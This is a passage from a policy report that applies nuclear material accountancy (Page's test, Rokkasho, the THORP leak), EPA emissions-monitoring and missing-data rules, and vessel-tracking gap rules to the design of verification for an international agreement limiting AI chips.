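Analysts correct for this by converting each balance into a standardized residual called SITMUF (standardized independent transformed MUF). They predict the new balance from the earlier ones, subtract the prediction, and divide the difference by its standard deviation.

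Suppose, for example, that the standard deviation is 2 kg for each measurement of the stock and 1 kg for the measurement of each period's net transfers. The variance of a balance is 2² + 2² + 1² = 9, so its standard deviation is 3 kg. Two successive balances share one stock measurement with opposite signs, so their covariance is −4 and their correlation is −4/9, or −0.44. If the first balance is −4.5 kg, the best prediction for the second is therefore +2 kg. If the second is actually +5 kg, only 3 kg of it is unexpected. The standard deviation of the unexpected part is √(9 − 16/9), or about 2.7 kg, so SITMUF is 3/2.7, or about 1.1. Dividing the raw 5 kg by 3 would have given 1.7, which overstates the evidence of a loss.

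If no material is missing and the operator has stated its measurement errors correctly, SITMUF values vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of one. A steady loss pushes them upward.

### Page's test

The statistician E. S. Page published a test in 1954 that adds up small deviations until they become convincing. With x_t as the SITMUF value for period t, the analyst calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

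and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each time makes the sum drift back toward zero when nothing is wrong. The sum also can't go below zero, so a long run of good balances doesn't build up credit that could hide a later loss.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test*, the documentation for a program that simulates these accounts, explains that a small k is better for detecting slow losses and a large k for abrupt ones. The rule of thumb is to set k to half the loss that the analyst wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. Some analysts run two versions of the test on the same data, one for each kind of loss.

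The series below uses k = 0.5 and h = 4. From the fourth balance onward, someone removes enough plutonium to raise each SITMUF value by 1.

| Balance | Random error | Effect of the loss | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | −1.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
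| 8 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 4.2 (alarm) |

*Illustrative figures, in standard deviations.*

No single balance here is remarkable. An honest plant would exceed even the highest value, 1.8, about once in 28 balances. The alarm comes on the seventh balance after the loss began, slightly sooner than the average of about eight for these settings. If the thief took 2 kg per balance, 14 kg would be gone by then, nearly two significant quantities. With a balance every ten days, Page's test would detect the loss after 70 days, much sooner than a yearly balance could but too late to meet the one-month goal.

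### False alarms and systematic error

Lowering h would detect losses sooner but cause more false alarms. With h at 4, an honest plant would get a false alarm about once in 340 balances, or every nine years if it calculated three balances a month. With h at 3, the test would detect the same loss about two balances sooner, but a false alarm would come about every three years. A plant that ran separate tests on several process areas would get proportionately more false alarms. Each alarm requires new samples and an investigation, and could lead to an accusation against the state.

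These rates also depend on how large the operator says its measurement errors are. Ehinger and Johnson call the lack of reliable error figures a major problem at Tokai, Japan's first large reprocessing plant. If the true errors were one and a half times the stated ones, false alarms would come about every 40 balances instead of every 340. Overstated errors are more dangerous. If the operator claimed errors twice as large as the real ones, the loss in the table would raise each value by only 0.5, which k would cancel, and S_t might take a very long time to reach the threshold. An operator hiding a loss therefore has a reason to overstate its errors, so inspectors need their own evidence of how large the errors are.

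Frequent balances do little against systematic error, which is the same in every measurement. If the instrument that measures incoming material read 0.3% too high, the example plant would overstate each month's receipts by 2 kg, and every monthly balance would show a 2 kg loss, as if someone were stealing it. Random errors partly cancel over time. If the monthly errors of 6.7 kg were all random, the year's total would be uncertain by about 23 kg, compared with 80 kg if they were all systematic. Daily balances would not reduce the 80 kg.

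Reprocessing plants have had errors of this kind. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA found that the operator filtered its samples before analysis, so the accounts left out plutonium in undissolved particles. During Rokkasho's commissioning, staff discovered that air bubbles were collecting under metal sheaths in the tank that measures the dissolved fuel, which distorted the pressure readings. The operator had to cut away the sheaths at great expense.

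Analysts can estimate a plant's usual bias from past balances and subtract it. Nakahara and colleagues studied this method in a computer simulation of a large fuel plant and expect the remainder to be a relatively sensitive indicator of loss. But the method can only reveal a change, because if a diversion was already under way when analysts estimated the bias, they would subtract the diversion too.

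### Tokai, Rokkasho and Japan's fuel plants

Japan has used near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) for decades at plants under IAEA safeguards. Researchers studied it from 1978 at Tokai, which could reprocess about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, and the operator and the IAEA closed the accounts monthly. Ehinger and Johnson date NRTA's introduction to 1991, while Richet (2014), in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, gives 2000. They may be referring to different versions of the system.

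Richet, an IAEA official, also describes NRTA at three neighboring plants. NRTA began in 1999 at a plant that makes mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium, in 2007 at a smaller MOX plant, and in 2014 at a plant that converts plutonium solution to powder. The IAEA uses the results to decide where to follow up.

At Tokai, near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) gave inspectors a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) sooner, but the software was awkward and its results regularly needed interpretation. The plant was only partly digital, so its accounting office had no direct data feed and gave inspectors the figures on diskettes. The IAEA still had one inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever the plant was running, and more during the monthly inventory.

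Rokkasho is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes a year. Its automatic sampling system can't sample many tanks at once, so a monthly check could not cover enough of the stock. The IAEA chose instead to check the inventory about every ten days, using fewer samples each time. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras.

To save money and space, Japan and the IAEA shared many of these instruments, as well as a laboratory at the site. Sharing was difficult because the IAEA needs proof that nobody has altered the readings of any instrument the operator can reach, and most of the systems were designed with few protections against tampering. Adding them later raised costs significantly. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent instruments wherever possible, and suggest that IAEA ownership might have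 been cheaper overall.

They also recommend that neither the operator nor the state normally see the IAEA's measurements before the operator has declared its own, because the operator could otherwise adjust its declaration to match. A compute agreement could adopt the same rule, requiring a data center to report its chip count before learning what the verifier's meters recorded.

It is hard to measure how well NRTA works because there are no known diversions at these plants to test it against, so analysts have to rely on simulations. Ehinger and Johnson write that specialists always knew that the available measurements could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity at a commercial plant. The IAEA therefore added cameras, monitoring of flows between tanks, short-notice visits and random samples at Rokkasho to show that the plant was operating as declared. Ehinger and Johnson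 think the agency's most valuable resource is still a well-trained inspector on site.

Rokkasho has processed spent fuel in tests but has never operated commercially. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported in May that the plant's completion date had been postponed 27 times. The official deadline is the end of March 2027, but the local governor expects another delay. On July 28, the plant's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, was still preparing documents for design approval while carrying out inspections, according to its progress report *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026).

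The plant will start well below its design capacity. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the operator expects to reprocess its first 70 tonnes between October 2027 and March 2028, and to reach 400 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030. At that rate the plant would yield 3,200 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 32 kg, or four significant quantities.

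### The THORP leak

In 2005 the accounts at Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield, revealed a large loss, but only after at least eight months. The plant dissolved spent fuel in acid, passed the liquid through a centrifuge and weighed it in suspended tanks before separating the plutonium. Livens and Bodel recount what went wrong in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, drawing on the investigation by the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

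The weighing tanks swayed when jets stirred their contents. The original design included restraints to limit this movement, but they were removed in 1997 because of a change in how staff operated the tank. The swaying gradually cracked a pipe where it entered one of the tanks. By August 2004 the pipe was leaking onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell built to hold any spill.

The accounts showed a sign of the leak almost at once. Operators compare the amount of plutonium and uranium that a reactor's owner reports shipping with the amount the plant measures on arrival. The plant's measurement did not include liquid that leaked before reaching the tank. Modern Power Systems gives the first discrepancy as 0.59%, against a tolerance of 0.45% in either direction. It caused no concern, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency*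 (2005). This was probably because such differences are common. The shipper's figure comes from a calculation of what happened inside the reactor, and Tokai's records contained a different bias for each type of reactor.

In January 2005 the pipe broke completely and the leak sped up, as World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* describes. By March the discrepancy had reached 3%, too large to explain away, so the company investigated. On April 20 a remote camera found about 83,000 liters of liquid in the cell, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

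The figures came late partly because the plant drew them up at the end of each processing campaign, and the sampling and calculations could then take more than a month. They were meant to show that Britain was meeting its non-proliferation commitments, and nobody at the plant was supposed to use them to look for leaks.

Staff had other ways to detect a leak, and the plant's safety case relied on these working within days. Staff were supposed to sample the sumps, the low points where spilled liquid would collect, every three months. But the equipment had had problems since 1995, and between November 2003 and April 2005 they obtained only one sample from the main sump. It was taken in August 2004 and contained 50 grams of uranium per liter, which should have been enough to reveal the leak. Samples from elsewhere in the cell also contained uranium that winter. But teams disagreed about who was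 responsible for the results, and some of the people who might have checked them had no training in the software.

The sump also had a level gauge, but its float was stuck. The gauge began to work when investigators tapped the tube, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 meters. Maintenance staff had calibrated the gauge without checking that the float could move. Since 2000, the gauge had spent 85% of its operating time signaling that the level was too low, and staff had learned to ignore it. The control system listed alarms from the whole plant together, so each new alarm pushed the old ones further down the screen.

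A similar leak in 1998 had led to 28 internal recommendations, mostly about sump monitoring, but the company kept no formal record of whether anyone had carried them out. The cell contained the 2005 spill and nobody was hurt. The operator pleaded guilty to breaching its license and paid a £500,000 fine, and the regulator didn't allow the plant to restart until January 2007.

More frequent accounts might have exposed the leak sooner, because Page's test is good at detecting a run of small losses in the same direction. But THORP already had an out-of-tolerance balance and a contaminated sample in the summer of 2004, and staff acted on neither. A compute agreement should require a named official to explain any discrepancy above a set size by a fixed date, and an inspector to visit if the explanation fails.

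### What carries over to chips

The most important difference is that chips can be counted. Nuclear inspectors use bulk accounting for material that operators must measure and item accounting for objects that they can count and identify. Rokkasho uses both. Spent fuel arrives in individually numbered assemblies, and cameras and radiation detectors follow each one to the machine that cuts it up. After that, the plutonium is bulk material, whereas an AI chip remains an item from the factory to the scrapyard.

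An honest chip count should therefore balance exactly. Suppose a data center opens the month with 40,000 chips, receives 5,000, sends out 1,200 and closes with 43,790. The MUF is

40,000 + 5,000 − 1,200 − 43,790 = 10.

If a count comes up ten chips short, either the chips are missing or the records are wrong, and the operator can use serial numbers to identify which chips to look for. No test of statistical significance is needed. The error also doesn't grow with the size of the site, so a careful count of a million chips can be as exact as a count of a thousand, provided that every site counts at the same time or a registry tracks the chips in transit. A compute agreement may need much more precise accounts than a nuclear plant can produce. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is 0.016% of a site with 100,000 H100s, while 8 kg of plutonium is 0.1%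 of the example plant's yearly flow.

The statistical methods become useful again when a verifier estimates the number of chips from a site's electricity use. More frequent readings would not improve the estimate of the total, because uncertainty about cooling and other overheads is a systematic error, but they could reveal a change. The verifier could subtract the site's usual difference between metered and expected power from each new difference, then apply Page's test to the results. For example, 1,000 extra chips would raise the peak demand of a 100-megawatt site by about 1.7%. If weekly peaks normally varied by 2%, the settings used above would detect the increase after about eleven weeks on average. This assumes that each week's variation is independent of the last, which may not hold if workloads rise and fall over several months.

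A correct count can hide a substitution, because replacing 500 new chips with 500 old or broken ones would not change the total. The detectors at Rokkasho guard against a similar trick by measuring both neutrons and gamma rays, because some reactor parts emit gamma rays but only spent fuel emits both. The equivalent for chips is the signed challenge used in location checks, provided the inspector can confirm which board sent each reply. The balance also can't show whether a chip is running, broken or in storage, so the status column needs separate evidence.

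Undeclared chips are a harder problem, because MUF only compares a state's records with the stock at its declared sites. If a state keeps smuggled chips at an undeclared site, they are missing from both the opening and closing inventories, so MUF stays at zero however often the state reports. Nuclear accounts would miss a secret plutonium plant for the same reason.

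## How continuous emissions monitoring handles calibration and missing data

An agreement that relied on data feeds from data centers would need rules for what to record when a feed fails, and evidence that the instruments were accurate while they worked. American power plants have followed rules on both since the 1990s.

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut emissions of sulfur dioxide (SO2), which comes from burning coal and oil and makes rain acidic. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits total emissions and divides the limit into one-ton allowances. Plants can trade allowances, but each plant must end up with enough to cover its emissions for the year. A plant that falls short pays a penalty and gives up future allowances. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains that trading depends on a ton from one plant being equal to a ton from any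 other, so all plants have to measure emissions consistently.

The program covered 3,236 generating units at 1,135 plants in 2023, according to EPA's *Progress Report*. It is still running, and EPA (2026) scheduled its 34th annual allowance auction for March 31, 2026.

### From the smokestack to the public file

The monitoring rules are in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR Part 75). At a coal plant, one instrument in the smokestack measures the concentration of SO2 and another measures the flow of gas. A computer calculates emissions for each hour from the two readings. The record must cover every hour the unit runs, including startups and breakdowns. Each hourly value has a code showing whether the plant measured or estimated it.

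Many units that burn gas or oil are allowed to calculate their SO2 emissions from fuel records instead of monitoring them continuously. Under the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, a related set of trading programs, only 16.4% of units monitored SO2 continuously in 2023, but those units accounted for 99% of the emissions, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024). A compute agreement could likewise reserve its most expensive instruments for the largest sites.

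Each plant's computer sends an electronic file directly to EPA within 30 days of the end of every quarter. The file includes the hourly data and the results of the daily instrument checks, according to J. J. Keller's *§75.64 Quarterly reports* (2023), a commercial reprint of the filing rule. EPA staff and software then audit the data. EPA publishes the hourly values on its website, so outsiders can look for errors too. Catalyst Cooperative's *EPA Hourly Continuous Emission Monitoring System (CEMS)*, a public copy of the data, covers 1995 to the second quarter of 2026.

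Plants measure emissions continuously but report them quarterly. The file for January to March is due on April 30, when its newest reading is a month old. It remains the latest file until the end of July, when that reading is four months old. If a chip inventory were reported on this schedule and grew at the illustrative 3% a month, the true stock would exceed the reported one by about 13% at the end of July. The delay matters little for acid rain, because EPA compares emissions with allowances only once a year.

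### Calibration and the test against a second instrument

Plants check their monitors every day the unit runs. They test a gas monitor by feeding it a gas of known concentration. The reading must not differ from that concentration by more than 5% of the monitor's span, which is roughly the top of its measuring range. A monitor with a span of 1,000 parts per million (ppm) can therefore be off by up to 50 ppm. Each quarter, the plant's software also compares the gas flow with the unit's output of electricity or steam. If the flow per unit of output has drifted too far from its value in the last full test, the flow monitor is probably faulty.

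The full test is a relative accuracy test audit, which plants carry out once or twice a year. A qualified team brings portable instruments to the stack and measures the emissions alongside the plant's own monitor, using a method that EPA has approved. If R is the average reference value, M is the average from the plant's monitor and c is an allowance for random scatter, the relative accuracy is

(|R − M| + c) / R × 100%.

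The monitor passes if its relative accuracy is 10% or less, and a plant that achieves 7.5% or less may test once a year instead of twice. Suppose the team's average is 200 ppm, the plant's is 192 ppm and the allowance is 4 ppm. The relative accuracy is then (8 + 4)/200, or 6%, so the monitor passes and the plant may test once a year.

The monitor in this example still reads 4% low, and a plant could save allowances by leaving it that way. The rules therefore require the plant to multiply its later readings by a bias adjustment factor, here 200/192 or about 1.04, until the next test. They don't allow a plant to lower the readings of a monitor that reads too high, so the owner has a reason to repair it.

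If a monitor fails the test or misses the deadline, the plant must treat the monitor's readings as invalid and report substitute values until the monitor passes. A failure may also lead to a site inspection. Most monitors do far better than the rules require. EPA (2022) reports a median relative accuracy of 3.5% for SO2 monitors in 2021, based on 324 tests.

Comparison with an independent instrument can reveal systematic errors that frequent nuclear balances miss. A compute verifier could make this comparison by connecting its own calibrated meter to a data center's power supply for a few days. It would need a stricter accuracy standard than EPA's, because at the 100-megawatt site that held about 60,000 chips, a 10% error in the power reading would equal the power used by about 6,000 chips, enough to hide a sizable cluster.

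### Filling a gap

When a monitor stops working, the plant may use an approved backup monitor. If it has none, it must fill each missing hour with a substitute value. The value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of operating hours with valid data. EPA (2021) explains that the calculation covers the last 8,760 operating hours, or one year of continuous operation.

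The table shows the SO2 tiers in eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the government's online text of the rule, as of August 17, 2026. The last two columns apply them to an imaginary unit that normally emits one ton an hour at 200 ppm. Its readings just before and after the gap in its data average 200 ppm. Over the last 720 valid hours (30 days), 90% of its readings were at or below 260 ppm, 95% were at or below 300 ppm, and the highest was 400 ppm. The most it could emit, given its fuel, is 1,000 ppm. Its flow monitor keeps working throughout.

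| Monitor availability | Value for each missing hour | Tons charged for a 6-hour gap | Tons charged for a 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after; if the gap exceeds 24 hours, the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher | 6 | 39 |
| 90% to just under 95% | Average of the hours before and after; if the gap exceeds 8 hours, the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher | 6 | 45 |
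| 80% to just under 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 12 | 60 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 30 | 150 |

The unit probably emitted about 30 tons during the longer gap. It is charged for 39 tons if its monitor is reliable and 150 if it is unreliable. The charge rises as the monitor's availability falls because high emissions are more likely to have gone unrecorded when a lot of data is missing. An owner who switched off the monitor whenever the plant burned dirty coal would soon be charged for every missing hour as if the plant had burned its worst coal.

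A plant with a good record can miss many hours of data before it falls into a lower tier. Its availability drops below 95% only after 438 missing hours in the lookback period, and below 80% only after 1,752, or 73 days of running. The rules also allow lower substitute values if a unit has equipment that removes SO2 from its exhaust and the owner can show that the equipment was working properly during the gap. In the bottom tier, the owner could then use the higher of the maximum expected concentration and 1.25 times the highest controlled reading from the last 720 valid hours. If the 400 ppm reading came from such a unit and 500 ppm was the higher of the two values, the emissions recorded for the 30-hour gap would fall from 150 tons to 75.

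The general principle is to fill each gap with a value unfavorable to whoever failed to provide the data. For oxygen, the rules require low substitute values rather than high ones, because a low reading leads to a higher calculated result.

The missing-data tiers do not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) dates the latest revisions to Part 75 to January 2008, though the filing rule lists an amendment from 2011.

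### Whether the incentive works

Plants rarely need substitute values. EPA (2021) analyzed about 181 million operating hours from 2015 to 2019 and found that plants had measured 99.4% of the data. They had substituted 0.9% of the SO2 concentration data. By the end of 2020, the median SO2 monitor had an availability of 99.8%. However, about 42% of the substituted hours across all measurements used the methods most likely to overstate emissions, so the harsher tiers do apply to a small group of monitors.

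These figures are consistent with the missing-data rule creating a strong incentive, but they don't prove that it caused the high availability. Plants also have a legal duty to keep their monitors working, and other pollution programs use the same data.

The rule's financial incentive has almost disappeared. In the example, an unreliable monitor adds 120 tons to the probable emissions. Allowances for those tons would have cost about $103,000 at the $860.07 price in EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction*, but $1.20 at the one-cent price in EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*. According to EPA's *2024 SO2 Allowance Auction*, one bidder bought all 125,000 of that year's immediately usable allowances for $2,500.

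Every facility in the program held enough allowances to cover its reported emissions in 2022, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2023). This was easy to do because allowances were nearly free, and it doesn't show that the reports were accurate. The drop in emissions is a better sign of success. Annual SO2 emissions were 852,000 tons in 2022, 93% below 1995, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024), though cheaper natural gas and other pollution rules account for some of the drop.

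### A named person still signs

Automatically measured emissions data still require a signed declaration. The owners of each unit must appoint a designated representative, who is responsible for the unit's compliance and the accuracy of its data. eCFR's *§ 72.21 Submissions* requires this person to certify that they have personally examined the submission and, after asking the people responsible for the information, believe it to be "true, accurate, and complete". They must also acknowledge that a false statement could lead to a fine or imprisonment. EPA can act on a submission only if it is signed.

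Every quarterly report includes a further certification, in which the representative states whether the plant recorded its data according to the rules, including the quality checks. If the plant used the lower substitute values for units with pollution controls, the representative must also certify that the controls were working within their stated limits and that the values do not systematically understate emissions.

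A unit that runs all quarter produces about 2,200 hourly values for each quantity it measures. The representative can't personally vouch for each value, so they vouch for the process that produced them. This is a practical way to divide responsibility in a compute agreement. If a meter broke, the missing values would be filled in under the missing-data rules, with no implication of wrongdoing. An official who certified a return knowing that the operator had disconnected the meter would be answerable for a false statement.

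### Where enforcement is weaker

American plants face regular audits and credible penalties, so research in China and India gives a better idea of what automated monitoring can do without them.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) studied China's automation of its city air monitors. Local officials had been able to influence the readings Beijing used to judge them, but the new stations sent their data directly to the central government. The study made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the day each city automated. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Because cities automated on different dates, it is unlikely that the air itself suddenly got worse, and the earlier readings were probably too low.

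The result is strong evidence against the old data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the machines, because automation also took control of the readings away from local officials, which may have mattered more. The study covers stations that measure a city's air, not monitors inside a polluter's smokestack.

*Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (2018), by Karplus, Zhang and Almond, compares the SO2 concentrations that coal plants reported from their continuous smokestack monitors with satellite measurements. The reported concentrations fell by about 14% after China tightened its limits for coal plants in July 2014. The satellite data broadly agreed with the reports in regions with looser limits, but did not confirm the reported drop in the regions with the toughest limits, where plants had the most to gain from under-reporting.

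This pattern suggests that some plants manipulated or selectively omitted data, but it can't show which ones. A satellite measures all the SO2 over a wide area, including emissions from factories and homes, and weather affects the result. Satellites would be even less useful for checking reports of chip activity, which leaves no comparable plume.

The most encouraging evidence is a randomized trial of a market in particle emissions in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, India. Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan ran it with the state regulator and report the results in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025). The trial covered 317 plants, all with continuous monitors. About half joined the market, and the others stayed under the existing pollution limits. Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than the others and held enough permits to cover their emissions 99%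 of the time.

Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from the market and not from monitoring alone. The trial shows that a regulator with limited resources can run a market on automated data, at least in one city with researchers closely involved. It is weaker evidence on whether plants would have tampered with their monitors over a longer period or with more money at stake.

Together, these studies suggest that automated data are most credible when the party being judged doesn't control the instrument, which supports Ehinger and Johnson's advice that verifiers have their own instruments.

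### Counting a silent data center at full capacity

A compute agreement that limited the number of operating chips could adapt the missing-data tiers. Suppose a site has a declared capacity of 60,000 chips and normally reports 45,000 in operation. If a reliable feed failed for a few hours, the verifier would keep using 45,000. After a longer gap, it would use a high value from the site's recent history. If the feed was often down, it would count all 60,000.

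Counting the extra 15,000 chips would penalize the state only if it was already close to its limit. If the limit were a million chips and the state's feeds had shown 990,000 in operation, the addition would put it 5,000 over. If they had shown 900,000, the state could let the site stop reporting without penalty, much as a power plant can now buy extra allowances for pennies. The agreement would then need some other penalty, such as an automatic inspection.

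Declared capacity is also a weaker ceiling than the one EPA uses. A plant's fuel limits how much SO2 it can emit, but a state could understate a data center's capacity and install more chips than it declared. A cautious verifier would base the ceiling on the site's power supply. For the 100-megawatt site, the earlier estimates went up to 69,000 chips, so a ceiling of the declared 60,000 could be too lenient.

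The operator might also prepare for a gap by running few chips for a month before cutting the feed. A 30-day lookback would then produce a low substitute value. A compute agreement should use a longer lookback, perhaps a year, and go straight to assuming full capacity if the gap continued.

The rule would be fair if states agreed to it in advance, if short faults carried no penalty, and if operators could correct the count with other evidence, such as a backup meter reading or an inspector's visit showing that only 45,000 chips had been running. It would also be reasonable to hold operators responsible for equipment they maintain.

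It would be unfair to penalize a state for a failure it could not prevent, such as a fault in the verifier's own server. Sabotage is a more serious danger. Power plants have little to gain from disabling each other's monitors, but a government might attack a rival's data feed to push the rival over its limit. An overcount should therefore trigger an investigation and not be treated as a violation by itself.

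Even a fair substitute count could not account for everything an operator might conceal when a site stops reporting. For acid rain, an overestimate of the tons covers whatever the plant emitted, because the program limits total emissions. But if an agreement also restricted what chips were used for, counting all 60,000 would not show whether they had trained a prohibited model or whether the operator had moved some of them elsewhere. The verifier would also have to consider whether the missing reports were a sign of concealment.

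## How ship and fishing-vessel tracking treats a silent transmitter

A ship "goes dark" when others stop receiving a signal they expect from it. The cause may be a fault, a lawful decision by the captain or an attempt to hide something. Signals are lost so often that governments have rules for what the crew must do next, and researchers have developed ways to identify suspicious cases. An agreement on AI chips would need both, because data feeds from hundreds of sites would also fail regularly.

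### An open broadcast and a confidential report

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the signal, including satellite companies. An International Maritime Organization rule requires AIS on most large ships on international voyages but exempts fishing vessels (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, 2022). The crew enter some of the details by hand, and AIS cannot check them.

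Authorities use a vessel monitoring system (VMS) to enforce fishing rules. A unit fixed to the vessel reports the vessel's position to the flag state, the country where it is registered. Under European Union rules, the flag state automatically passes the data to another member state while the vessel is in that state's waters. The captain must not override the unit, cut its power, obstruct its antenna or use it to send false data. The table combines these rules with the summary in the European Union's *EU Report on the implementation of IATTC Resolution C-23-11*.

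| | AIS | VMS in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| EU fishing vessels that must carry it | Over 15 meters | Over 12 meters |
| Who receives the data | Anyone in range, including satellites | The flag state and the state whose waters the vessel is in |
| Interval | 2 seconds to 3 minutes | 2 hours, or 30 minutes near restricted areas; generally 30 minutes from July 10, 2027 |
| When the captain may switch it off | When the crew is in imminent danger | In port, after notifying the authorities |

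Keeping tracking data confidential removes one reason to switch off a transmitter. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, found that American trawlers off Alaska often switched off AIS, probably to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. US authorities could still follow them through VMS, which is confidential. A cloud company might likewise refuse to publish its chip counts but agree to send them to a verifier bound to secrecy.

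But outsiders can't check a confidential feed. Fleets from distant countries fish just outside the waters of Argentina and West Africa, and Welch and colleagues think it unlikely that local authorities can see the fleets' VMS data. A rival state would likewise be unable to check a data center's feed if it went only to the data center's own government.

### When the unit fails

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025) has set the procedure for a failed VMS unit since January 10, 2026. The captain must send the vessel's position by some other means at least every four hours. (Britain's *General Conditions for Access to Waters and Resources* sets the same interval.) A captain who misses these reports must send the data at once or return to port. The vessel may not leave port again until the flag state confirms that the unit works, although the authorities can make exceptions,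 for example to let it sail elsewhere for repairs.

The authorities also watch for gaps themselves and must contact the captain or the operator if they receive nothing for 12 hours. If this happens to a vessel more than three times in a calendar year, the flag state must check the unit thoroughly and investigate whether anyone has tampered with it. No one has to prove bad intent first, so the authorities can examine the vessel without accusing its owner of anything.

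Several of these rules would suit data centers. The authorities label manual reports to distinguish them from automatic ones. A VMS unit must also store its positions when it can't transmit and send them later, so a broken satellite link delays the record without leaving a gap. A power meter could do the same during a network fault. If a captain switches the unit off in port, the first position it reports afterwards must be within 500 meters of its last. The equivalent for chips would be comparing the serial numbers at a site before and after a gap. Matching lists would show that no chips had left for good, but not what the chips had done in the meantime.

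Sometimes a vessel's data goes missing because its tracker supplier has stopped passing it on. In August 2025 the Marine Management Organisation (MMO), which regulates fishing in England, confirmed that a company supplying trackers for boats under 12 meters had stopped forwarding their data to the national hub. The two sides still had no agreement in January 2026, according to MMO's *I-VMS licence condition requirements for under-12 metre fishing vessels registered in England*, and the agency promised a "measured" approach. In June it announced a deal with another supplier, according to its *Inshore Vessel Monitoring System (I-VMS) devices for under-12 metre fishing vessels*. Boats with working trackers could therefore be missing from the official record for months through no fault of their owners or crews. If a compute agreement relied on one vendor's software, a contract dispute could stop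 reports from many data centers at once.

### Telling a disabled transmitter from a coverage gap

AIS signals have gaps for three basic reasons, according to Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*. Too many ships may be transmitting in one place, the equipment on the ship or at the receiver may be poor, or the crew may have switched the transmitter off.

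Welch and colleagues tried to isolate the third cause in 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They first excluded the gaps that were hardest to interpret, including those within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with each other and tracking passes from land receivers to satellites. They also excluded gaps in areas where satellites usually pick up ten or fewer positions per vessel per day, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, which may only mean that few satellites were overhead.

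They then looked at how well receivers had picked up each vessel's signal just before it went silent. If at least 14 positions had arrived in the previous 12 hours, they classed the gap as deliberate, because a strong signal that suddenly stops is more suspicious than a weak one that fades out.

The method found 55,368 suspected cases of disabling. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one. Together, the gaps hid 3% to 6% of the vessels' time at sea, depending on how one treats gaps longer than two weeks.

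Welch and colleagues tested their rule on gaps that they had labeled using data from another satellite company. Of the gaps that the rule flagged as deliberate, 86% were. If that rate holds for the full dataset, about 7,800 of the 55,368 flagged gaps were not deliberate. In the test, the rule also wrongly flagged 3.7% of the gaps that were not deliberate. The researchers chose the rule to limit false accusations, and their overall accuracy score implies that it caught only about 47% of the deliberate gaps in the test.

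Even a correct result doesn't show why a vessel went dark, so Welch and colleagues compared the places where vessels went dark with the places where they fished normally. The best single predictor was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on a fishing vessel's catch at sea and so help hide where it was caught. Vessels also tended to go dark around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing zones end. One such vessel, the Oyang 77, switched off AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside the zone.

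Other patterns suggest lawful motives. Tuna vessels often stopped transmitting near areas with pirate attacks, and trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds. In one case, a vessel switched off its own transmitter but left on a beacon attached to its fishing gear, which let the researchers see that the vessel was transferring its catch to a cargo ship during the gap. Both vessels had permission for the transfer.

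### Vessels that never broadcast

Looking for gaps works only for vessels that transmit in the first place. To find the rest, researchers compare AIS with satellite radar, which detects a ship's hull through cloud and darkness whether or not the ship is transmitting.

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared satellite images of the world's busiest coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. They found no public track for 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels or for 21–30% of other vessel activity, mostly transport and energy.

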